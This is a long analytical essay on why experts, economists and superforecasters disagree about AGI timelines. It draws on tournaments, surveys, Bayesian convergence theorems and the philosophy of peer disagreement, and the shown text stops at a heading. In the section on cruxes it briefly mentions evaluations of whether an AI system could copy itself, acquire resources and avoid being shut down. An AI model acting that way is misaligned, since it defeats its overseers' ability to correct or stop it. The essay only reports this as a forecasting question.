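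According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), Anthropic's researchers entered each survey respondent's answers into their own economic model, which gave median growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. The respondents didn't forecast growth themselves, and because all their answers went through the same model, the figures reveal little about whether they disagree on how the economy works. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a median growth forecast of 2.4% for 2025–29 from members of the public who were asked directly. Either people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or the model overstates those implications.

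Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap between 5.4% and 17.1%. Among those using AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the public. Both groups may be right about their own jobs, since Anthropic has reorganised much of its work around AI and few other employers have. So even in this survey, part of the disagreement is about how much people benefit from AI once they have it.

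### What economists take from others

Economists know a lot about how companies adopt technology and why gains in one task may not spread, but they have no independent way of estimating how fast AI will improve. Acemoglu used other researchers' estimates of what AI could do, and Jones and Tonetti extrapolated from past automation. The 14% that economists gave the rapid scenario is a judgement about AI research, and their training doesn't make them better at that than computer scientists. On the expert panel, the median economist gave that scenario 20%, compared with 10% in the main study. The researchers say this could reflect different respondents or a few more months of progress.

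A forecast of slow growth is therefore poor evidence that AGI will arrive late. An economist could consistently expect AGI in 2030 and growth of 4% a year for the decade after it. A growth forecast is better evidence about Ord's milestone, but still indirect, because science could speed up well before GDP does. Suppose a forecaster expects AI that can do nearly all mental work in 2030, and allows 5 to 15 years for laboratories, factories and regulators to adapt. The rate of scientific and technological progress would then have doubled by some point between 2035 and 2045. Economists could help narrow that ten-year range, but they would have to rely on someone else for the 2030 date.

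## Why debate and new results have not ended the disagreement

If AI researchers, psychologists and economists each know part of the answer, they should be able to improve their timelines by explaining those parts to one another. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried something similar by having experts and superforecasters argue for weeks or months, but neither project brought the two sides much closer together on AI. The first project covered threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI, and the second covered only the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. The organisers collected some timelines, but the date of AGI was a side question.

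### Months of argument, little movement

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity, according to Hadshar, who wrote up its timeline forecasts with the institute. Participants worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Asterisk Magazine, participants could also earn rewards for predicting what the other group would say, which required them to understand its best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

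In one question, superforecasters and experts predicted when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a 90% interval of 2029 to 2097, so each group's median was well inside the other's interval. One team wrote that its members differed mainly in whether they projected very recent trends forward or took a longer view. Those who took the longer view pointed out that AI was about 75 years old and that many predictions over that period had been too optimistic.

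Asterisk Magazine's example of the deadlock is the tournament's question about whether economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2100. The superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5% during the debate, while the AI experts' stayed at 25%. But Hadshar's figures show that the 25% came from only five people. In a survey after the tournament, the median was 5% among 23 AI experts and 3% among 78 superforecasters. The same AI experts gave AGI by 2070 a 20% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 13%. Nobody earned a reward for these answers, but the larger samples suggest that the two groups were closer than the tournament results indicated.

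Participants may also have had too little time for AI, because the tournament covered dozens of topics. The institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptical camp consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned camp consisted of 11 domain experts suggested by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

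The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding does not explain the result well, because each camp could summarise the other's arguments accurately. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

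Such small shifts may not be unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Many of those projects had produced new studies, whereas the AI participants had only each other's arguments and the existing evidence.

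### Why the cruxes were weak

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the two camps to look for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the long term. The question expected to narrow the gap between the camps most was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5.35%. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

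There is a simple mathematical reason why good cruxes are rare. Suppose two people give AGI by 2040 a 60% and a 20% chance, and both give some near-term event a 50% chance. If the event happens, they will move to 80% and 30%. If it doesn't, they will move to 40% and 10%. The gap will then be either 50 points or 30, which averages 40, exactly what it is today. In general, if both give the event a probability q, then

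a − b = q(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q)(a₀ − b₀),

where a and b are their present forecasts, a₁ and b₁ are their forecasts if the event happens, and a₀ and b₀ their forecasts if it doesn't. Each person's present forecast has to be the average of their possible future ones, so the average future gap has to equal the present one.

The two people can expect to get closer only if they expect different things in the near term. Suppose the one at 60% gives an event a 75% chance, and would move to 70% if it happens and 30% if it doesn't. The one at 20% gives it a 25% chance, and would move to 50% or 10%. The gap then halves to 20 points whether or not the event happens, because one of them will be surprised. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments, so those developments were unlikely to settle much of their disagreement.

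The two camps also found different questions most informative. The concerned camp cared most about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. An experiment that changed one camp's mind might therefore not change the other's.

### What carries over to timelines

The collaboration's results on risk don't show that people are equally unlikely to change their minds about dates. Both camps thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned camp. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned camp's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some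 sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that a long tail of tasks would still require people, which is close to the economists' argument about bottlenecks.

Part of the disagreement about risk was therefore about timing. The two camps gave similar probabilities, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned camp, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years. The concerned camp put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. This reflected different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned camp thought of large mammals dying out after humans arrived. People who believe the world changes slowly should also expect AGI later, at least if the milestone requires large changes in the world.

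Disagreements about timelines should still be easier to settle than disagreements about risk, because some timelines will soon be tested. A forecaster who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and one who expects it in the 2040s make very different predictions about the next two years, and that kind of near-term disagreement makes a good crux. Two forecasters whose central dates are 2040 and 2060 may have no such disagreement.

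Experts at the same organization can also disagree. Ege Erdil and a colleague at Epoch AI compared their timelines in an episode of the organization's podcast. Their timelines for important milestones differed by a factor of two or three, though they presumably saw much the same data.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of the 38 were about AI systems' test results. The table gives the probabilities that experts and superforecasters assigned in 2022 to what happened.

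| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
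| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, someone who had been undecided between the two groups' views of near-term AI should now favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1, the product of the four likelihood ratios. But all four results came from the same technology, and a forecaster who underestimated language models would have got every one wrong. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere between these two, probably nearer the lower one.

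The experts may also just be more optimistic about technology. Both they and the superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture far more than they have. The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters' on these questions. The median expert forecast for carbon dioxide captured in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01. Expecting faster progress made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage in AI came from knowing about AI.

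The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. These results give some support to extrapolation over two or three years. Extrapolation helps less with AGI, because forecasters can extend METR's trend in good faith and get dates anywhere from 2028 to the end of the 2030s.

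The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views about long-term risk. It didn't compare accuracy with AGI dates, so the two could still be related. But there were only 38 questions, and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely changed, so skilled forecasters had little chance to outperform the others.

### What the expert panel missed in 2026

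The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has also underestimated progress. It forecast a score of 14% on very hard programming problems in 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. The panel's forecast was therefore equivalent to about two solved problems, three fewer than the five GPT-5.2 solved. When the panel answered, the leading models had each solved just one problem, and three different ones between them. The set also changes over time, which makes its scores a rather erratic measure of progress.

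The panel did better on METR's time horizon, although that forecast also became dated quickly. In April and May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute researchers asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best published figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The forecasts could still prove right, but most of the expected increase had already happened with more than seven months left in the year.

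Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. If that pace held, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Yet the median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Either the experts expected a marked slowdown, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. Two people who agree about this December can still disagree about 2030, so checking the December forecast won't show who is right about the longer one.

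New results have changed people's views, but slowly. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI will be by 2040, which is a question about impact rather than timelines. They answered once in summer 2025 and again about nine months later, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Another 15% went up by more than a level, and 11% went down by more than a level even though AI progress had exceeded several of the panel's own forecasts in those nine months. Some of these changes are probably noise, since people rarely answer the same question identically twice.

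### Reading one result in two ways

People can respond differently to the same news without either of them reasoning badly. Suppose Ana and Ben both give AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and then an AI system reaches a very high score on a difficult benchmark. Ana had thought this 60% likely if AGI was near and 20% likely if it wasn't. Ben had thought it 40% likely in either case. Bayes' rule for revising a probability is

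new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if AGI is near ÷ chance of the result if it isn't).

Ana's ratio is 3, so her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and her probability rises to 75%. Ben's ratio is 1, so he stays at 50%. If the system had failed, Ana would have dropped to 33% and Ben would still have stayed at 50%.

Ana and Ben also made the same prediction about the benchmark. Ana's overall probability was 40%, the average of 60% and 20%, and Ben's was also 40%. Any scoring rule will give them the same score, whatever the AI system does. This is probably the main reason we can't tell from near-term accuracy whose long-run view to trust. People with very different timelines often agree on the forecasts that can be checked soon, but disagree about what the results would mean for AGI.

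Some real people share Ben's view that AGI depends on learning a job over months, as an employee does. They have little reason to change their timelines when a model solves harder self-contained problems. People like Ana think the abilities behind that success will carry over to other work. The two sides could make progress by choosing a test on which they expect different results, such as whether a model gets better at one company's work over several months, but another benchmark of self-contained problems wouldn't help.

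### Starting beliefs

Asterisk Magazine's essay of August 2026 explains the deadlock differently, though it is about explosive economic growth rather than timelines. Its author is a sceptic who took part in a published debate on the subject in 2023. The two sides still use the same arguments about bottlenecks, the speed of adoption and the limits of intelligence. The author argues that these arguments are weak, so they shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. The model by Jones and Tonetti, for example, gives explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so a reader can accept the whole model and still choose the assumptions that seemed reasonable beforehand. People's beliefs therefore depend mostly on a lifetime of experience, almost none of it about AI.

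Another hypothetical forecaster, Chloe, initially gives AGI by 2035 only a 5% chance but reads benchmark results exactly as Ana does, so comparing the two shows how far starting beliefs could explain the disagreement. The table shows how the forecasts change as AI systems succeed on one benchmark after another, assuming each success is independent evidence.

| Successes | Ana: starts at 50%, ratio 3 | Chloe: starts at 5%, ratio 3 | Ben: starts at 50%, ratio 1 |
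|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 93% | 50% |

One success widens the gap between Ana and Chloe from 45 to 61 percentage points, even though they completely agree about what the result means. After five successes, their beliefs nearly match. Ben starts with the same belief as Ana but never changes it. Different starting beliefs can delay agreement for a long time, but it may never come if people interpret the evidence differently.

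Some of the evidence fits Chloe's case. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the assumption that the world changes slowly, and the tournament team's long view of AI history is a similar starting belief. Superforecasters have also changed their forecasts as Chloe would. In 2022, their median forecast for advanced AI was 2060, 14 years after the experts'. By spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters put AGI at 2047, three years before the experts. The milestones and the people were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but the shift would be hard to explain if superforecasters had simply been ignoring the evidence.

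The essay is less convincing about who disagrees with whom. It treats economists and technologists as two camps, but Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* argues that the divide mostly disappears when both sides have to make forecasts. The panel's data mostly support this, showing more disagreement within fields than between them. Starting beliefs explain disagreements between individuals better than disagreements between professions, unless economists' lives are much more alike than the panel's data suggest.

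### When opinions merge

Mathematicians have worked out when people who see the same evidence must end up agreeing. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people who watch the same endless series of events and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The theorem requires that neither of them completely rules out anything to which the other gives some probability. Then, with probability 1,

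the largest value of |P(E | hₙ) − Q(E | hₙ)| over all events E → 0 as n → ∞.

Here hₙ is everything they have seen after n events, P and Q are their probabilities, and E is anything they could ask about the rest of the series. Their forecasts of what they will see next therefore become practically identical. They don't need to start with the same beliefs. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, by contrast, assumes identical priors, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls that assumption problematic.

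Ana and Chloe converge in the table because they meet the condition. Ana and Ben don't meet it, because each has ruled out what the other is sure of. In the example, Ana is certain that AI systems will eventually succeed on either 60% or 20% of such benchmarks, depending on whether AGI is near, while Ben is certain that the figure will be 40%. Real forecasters are seldom so dogmatic. If Ana and Ben both allowed for every possible success rate, they would come to agree about how AI systems will do on future benchmarks.

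They still might not agree about AGI. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz studied people who are unsure how closely the signals they see are related to what they want to know. Suppose that after hundreds of benchmarks, Ana and Ben both know that AI systems succeed on 60% of them. Ana had always thought a rate that high three times likelier if AGI was near, and Ben had thought it equally likely either way. Their final odds are

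starting odds × f(r if AGI is near) ÷ f(r if it isn't),

where r is the long-run success rate and f is how likely each of them thought that rate beforehand. Ana ends at 75% and Ben at 50%, and they stay there. More benchmarks would only confirm the 60%, which neither of them doubts any longer.

Acemoglu and his co-authors proved that this can happen even when people are only slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence. Whether it does depends on the tails of each person's distribution, meaning how much probability they leave for interpretations far from the one they favour.

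These theorems concern endless evidence of one kind, but forecasters have only a few years of evidence of several kinds, so the theorems don't show that AI experts will never agree. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't specify how long agreement will take, and agreement after a thousand benchmarks wouldn't help someone planning for 2030. Ana and Ben will agree by the end of 2035, when they can see whether AGI has arrived, provided they have settled on a definition by then.

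### Slow feedback

Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned before the tournament that slow feedback and a lack of good near-term proxies make forecasting contests poorly suited to long-run risks. The same is true of long AI timelines, since an organiser can't award a prize for accuracy about 2050 until 2050.

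Even the feedback that does arrive can be uninformative. One of the tournament's questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI experts, again only five people, gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. Both groups considered it much more likely that he won't, and that result would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1.

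Short timelines give clearer results, but not always as clear as people expect. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 50% chance and another gives it 5%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the evidence favours the longer timeline by only 95 to 50, or 1.9 to 1. If the first forecaster had made a narrower forecast, with a 90% chance by that date, the ratio would be 9.5 to 1. A forecaster whose distribution has a long tail can therefore miss the central date and reasonably claim to have been only a little wrong.

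Slow feedback may also make people careless. Karger and colleagues, who organised the tournament, argue that their result would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the risk of an embarrassing mistake is far away. In the tournament, strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

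That pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who believes that catastrophe requires AGI, and that AGI is at least a decade away, will consistently give a low probability for the next few years and a much higher one for the century. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for a related finding, that the same proponents overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be. This suggests that they thought their views were more widely shared than they were. Karger and colleagues' evidence concerns proponents of AI risk, so it can't show whether sceptics make the opposite mistake.

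### Incentives and self-selection

When people disagree with someone, the explanation they most readily give is the other person's incentives. The leaders of AI companies need investors, and a short timeline makes an investment more attractive. But this hasn't made them especially inaccurate so far, and in Todd's comparison their forecasts were closer to what happened than the superforecasters' were. Their motive to exaggerate is a reason to check their forecasts carefully, but it isn't evidence about the date.

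Researchers who work on AI risk have less obvious incentives. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration argued that, if these researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a probability from 0.1% to 2%. Superforecasters do seem to have little money or prestige at stake in the study itself. But they have a reputation for not getting carried away, and an academic who has spent years criticising AI hype would also have something to lose by changing sides. No study here measures the size of these effects.

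There is better evidence that people follow their own group. Both camps in the collaboration said they would learn a great deal from seeing whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people trust their peers to notice important new information than because they want to fit in. This is sensible for each person, but if everybody waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, evidence that would have persuaded each of them separately may persuade nobody for some time.

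Self-selection can keep two groups' forecasts apart even while individuals change their minds. Someone who comes to expect AGI within five years may go to work on AI safety or join an AI company, and someone who stops expecting it may leave for another field. The average timeline in each group could then stay the same for years while people moved between them. For the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately recruited people who strongly disagreed. Anyone easily persuaded by the other side's standard arguments would probably have changed their mind before the project began. This made the study a hard test of debate, and its result doesn't show that argument never works on undecided people. Measuring how often people change their minds would require following the same forecasters as they change jobs, which the institute could eventually do with its monthly panel.

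## Whether a forecaster should move toward experts who disagree

Suppose you have studied the evidence and expect AGI around 2032, then learn that someone who studied it just as carefully expects it around 2050. If you can't persuade them, you could keep your forecast, adopt theirs, or settle somewhere in between. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, and they mostly discuss it using examples much simpler than AI.

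Your independent impression is what you would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, while your all-things-considered view also takes account of what other people believe. The philosophers' question is about your all-things-considered view. You can find someone's argument unconvincing and still think you should change your forecast because they believe it.

### The restaurant bill

The best-known example comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). Five friends split a restaurant bill equally and add a 20% tip. You work out in your head that each share is $43, and one of your friends gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither of you is unusually tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks you should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He also thinks that if two equally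 good weather forecasters study the same data and give rain a 55% and a 45% chance, each should move toward the other's estimate.

Starting out very confident doesn't necessarily justify dismissing a disagreement. In another of Christensen's cases, a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and the ticket's number is the sum of three numbers printed on it. You add them up, see that the total doesn't match the winning number, and remain practically certain that the ticket lost. Your friend then adds them up and says she won. If she isn't joking, one of you added wrong, and it could as easily be you, so your confidence should fall a long way.

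Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this the equal weight view and defends it with a series of horse races. You and a friend judge many close finishes, and nobody tells you the official results. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed. After 100 disagreements you would expect to have won about 70 of them, so you would conclude that you were the better judge, without having checked a single result. Elga considers this absurd. His rule is

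P(I am right) = P₀(I would be right | we disagree, and C).

P₀ is what you believe when you set aside your reasoning about the disputed question, and C is whatever you have learned about the circumstances. If you expected beforehand to be right in 80% of disagreements on hot days, because your friend reasons badly in the heat, you can stay 80% confident that you are right when the two of you disagree on a hot day.

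The case for moving toward experts who disagree depends mostly on a principle that Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls Independence. Under this principle, you should judge how far to trust someone's opinion without relying on the reasoning behind your own. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 therefore can't dismiss an economist's forecast of 2050 on the grounds that AGI is coming in 2028. The forecaster can point out that a survey respondent spent only about 15 minutes on the questions, or answered in December 2024, because those would be weaknesses whatever date the respondent had given.

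Independence still lets you reject some answers outright. If your friend says each share of the bill is $450, more than the whole bill, you hardly need to change your mind. Christensen explains that you have checked the answer with reasoning much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend apparently hasn't. Few disputes about timelines allow such a check, though it might rule out a forecast that contradicts itself or depends on AI still lacking an ability it has already shown.

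### Whether the original evidence still counts

The philosopher Thomas Kelly is the best-known critic of the equal weight view. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), he argued that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's strong disagreement doesn't by itself make it unreasonable to keep your view. He later allowed disagreement more influence but still rejects equal weight.

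Kelly's main objection to splitting the difference, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), is that it ignores the evidence people started with. In one case, two people study the same material, which supports giving a hypothesis a 20% chance. One gives it 20% and the other gives it 80%. If they give both opinions equal weight, they should both end at 50%, whatever the material supported. In a second case, the evidence supports only 30%, but one person has arrived at 70% and the other at 90%, and after comparing notes they settle on 80%. Kelly finds it hard to believe that two people can make a baseless opinion reasonable just by discovering that they share it. Two AI enthusiasts who have both read too much into the same benchmark chart would be in this position.

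Kelly thinks the original evidence and other people's opinions both count. He describes a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it separately to several colleagues, all of whom reject it. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is sound. Splitting the difference is right for an outsider who knows only the opinions.

Christensen replies that the two people who settled on 80% have responded correctly to each other, but may still be unreasonable because they misread the original evidence. Conciliation is a response to the disagreement, which is only one piece of evidence, so it can't correct every earlier mistake. He thinks the person who correctly started at 20% should still move to about 50%, since it isn't irrational to respond to a disagreement that turns out to be misleading.

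Kelly and Christensen also disagree about whether a body of evidence supports only one reasonable degree of confidence. Kelly suspects that it often supports a range, and argues that the equal weight view depends on this being false. If your forecast and mine are both reasonable, it is unclear why either of us must change. Christensen answers with an example of two doctors who differ on how much simplicity matters compared with fit to the data, so one gives a diagnosis a 65% probability and the other gives it 35%. The treatment for that diagnosis is excruciating. It would be strange for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the colleague's 35% was just as well supported.

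With AI timelines, one forecaster may extrapolate from METR's long-run trend and another from its faster recent trend. Both choices seem reasonable. But if the first forecaster agrees that the faster trend is equally well supported, their forecast should probably take it into account. That favours Christensen's view, at least when other people will use the forecast to make plans.

In practice, the two philosophers' advice differs less than their theories do. Nobody has anything like a proof about the date of AGI, and Kelly finds it plausible that most people are too confident of their controversial opinions. A forecaster who follows Kelly will therefore usually move too, though one who has assessed the evidence better than the other side needn't move halfway to their view. But both sides think they have assessed it better. Worsnip defends a more gradual view in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*,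 on which disagreements range from those that call for a complete change of mind to those that call for almost none.

Philosophers still disagree about this question. *More Hope for Conciliationism* leaves open whether evidence of your own fallibility should change your beliefs about the world at all, but finds that if it should, something like conciliation probably follows. Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Since capable philosophers reject it, its supporters would seem to have a reason to doubt it.

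### Aumann's theorem

Economists have a famous result that seems to show that reasonable people can't knowingly disagree. Robert Aumann proved it in 1976. Suppose two people have the same prior P, the probabilities they assign before learning anything, and revise it by Bayes' rule. One learns I₁ and the other learns I₂, so their probabilities for an event A are

q₁ = P(A | I₁) and q₂ = P(A | I₂).

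If q₁ and q₂ are common knowledge between them, then q₁ = q₂. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

Forecasters who reach this kind of agreement don't necessarily settle on the average of their forecasts. Suppose Dana and Emil both start by giving AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and each then learns something different. Dana's evidence is three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2035 than if it doesn't, so she moves to 75%. Emil's is half as likely, so he moves to 33%. When they announce these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 3 × ½ = 1.5, and both should move to 60%, which is higher than the 54% average of their forecasts.

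If Emil's evidence had been as favourable as Dana's, both would have announced 75%, and both should then have moved to 90%. Christensen similarly argues that someone who is 92% confident should normally become more confident on hearing that a peer has independently reached 91%, although splitting the difference would make them slightly less confident. The equal weight view therefore needs a more careful formulation than "take the average". Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, show that several of the most obvious formulations don't work.

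Real forecasters don't meet all of Aumann's assumptions. One assumption is a common prior, which, as Kelly points out, means agreeing in advance about what any piece of evidence would show. AI forecasters often disagree about that, as the hypothetical Ana and Ben did about benchmark results. Kelly concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary disagreement among peers. Later researchers have weakened some of Aumann's other assumptions but haven't been able to do without the common prior.

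Forecasters also lack common knowledge of each other's beliefs, because survey answers can be well out of date when they appear, and most people see only a headline year, not the full distribution. The effects of question wording show that forecasters don't revise their beliefs strictly by Bayes' rule either. The theorem therefore can't be used to prove that someone with an unusual timeline is irrational, but it does suggest asking whether people who disagree with you have information you lack or interpret the same information differently. Exchanging information will be enough to resolve the disagreement only in the first case.

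### Who counts as a peer

Kelly counts people as epistemic peers on a question if they meet two conditions: they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and they are equals in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. An AI researcher and an economist forecasting when AI will double the pace of science usually fail the first condition, because the researcher knows more about training runs and the economist knows more about how long companies take to adopt new technology.

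Elga uses a looser test, under which someone is your peer if, before thinking the question through, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. This can vary by topic, so you might treat someone as a peer on arithmetic but not on euthanasia. For timelines, the test should be applied to each part of the forecast separately. The AI researcher should give the economist's view of adoption more weight than their own, and the economist should do the same with the researcher's view of training runs.

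King (2012), in *Disagreement*, notes that the sceptical argument from disagreement needs two claims: that you should give up a belief when an acknowledged peer rejects it, and that you are facing such a peer. Philosophers had paid much less attention to the second claim. In disagreements about AI timelines, that claim is often false. However, someone who isn't your peer may be better than you at judging the part of the question that matters most, so having few peers doesn't justify ignoring everyone.

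Elga argues that peers are scarce, so his view doesn't force people to suspend judgement about every controversy. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have already disagreed about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer.

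A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 may think an economist with longer timelines has also been wrong about scaling, benchmarks and the automation of research. If so, under Elga's rule, the forecaster doesn't have to give the economist equal weight. The economist can reason in the same way about the forecaster. The rule applies consistently to both sides, but it gives the people who disagree most very little reason to move toward each other.

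Unlike Ann and Beth's dispute, the dispute over timelines has some related questions with known answers. For example, the experts' better forecasts of AI test results in the 2022 tournament are a reason to trust them somewhat more on near-term AI, and this reason doesn't assume anything about the date of AGI. Forecasters who want to give an opponent's view less weight should rely on results like these where they can, instead of counting every unresolved disagreement as a mistake by the other side.

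Forecasters should also be suspicious of their own ratings of experts. Betts (2023) argues in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment* that good judges of who is a peer are hard to find. Someone with a strong opinion about AI is likely to find reasons to give higher ratings to experts who share it.

### Choosing experts and judging outside one's field

Most people who need a timeline can't assess the technical arguments themselves. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote that a novice choosing between two experts who disagree can look at how well each argues and responds to the other, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials they have, whether they have interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

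Goldman considered track records especially useful because a novice can often check a result, such as whether an eclipse happened when predicted, without understanding how the expert predicted it. But only the shorter AGI forecasts have had time to come true or fail. Credentials are a weaker guide because there are no degrees in predicting AGI. Experts' interests, such as those of AI company leaders, are easy to identify but hard to weigh. A novice who goes through the whole list will probably give some weight to several groups and have little basis for choosing one of them.

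An expert can also be a novice on part of the question. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is about people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they aren't. He thinks this is especially easy on questions that need methods or evidence from more than one field. Almost any forecast of transformative AI needs both technical and economic knowledge. An AI researcher trespasses by assuming that companies will adopt a capable system within a year, as does an economist who assumes that AI will improve as slowly as past technologies did.

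A forecast needs an answer to every part of the question, so forecasters can hardly avoid borrowing or guessing some answers outside their own expertise. They can say which answers those are. A reader could then keep an economist's estimate of the delay in adoption and replace the economist's guess about AI research.

### Composing forecasts instead of averaging them

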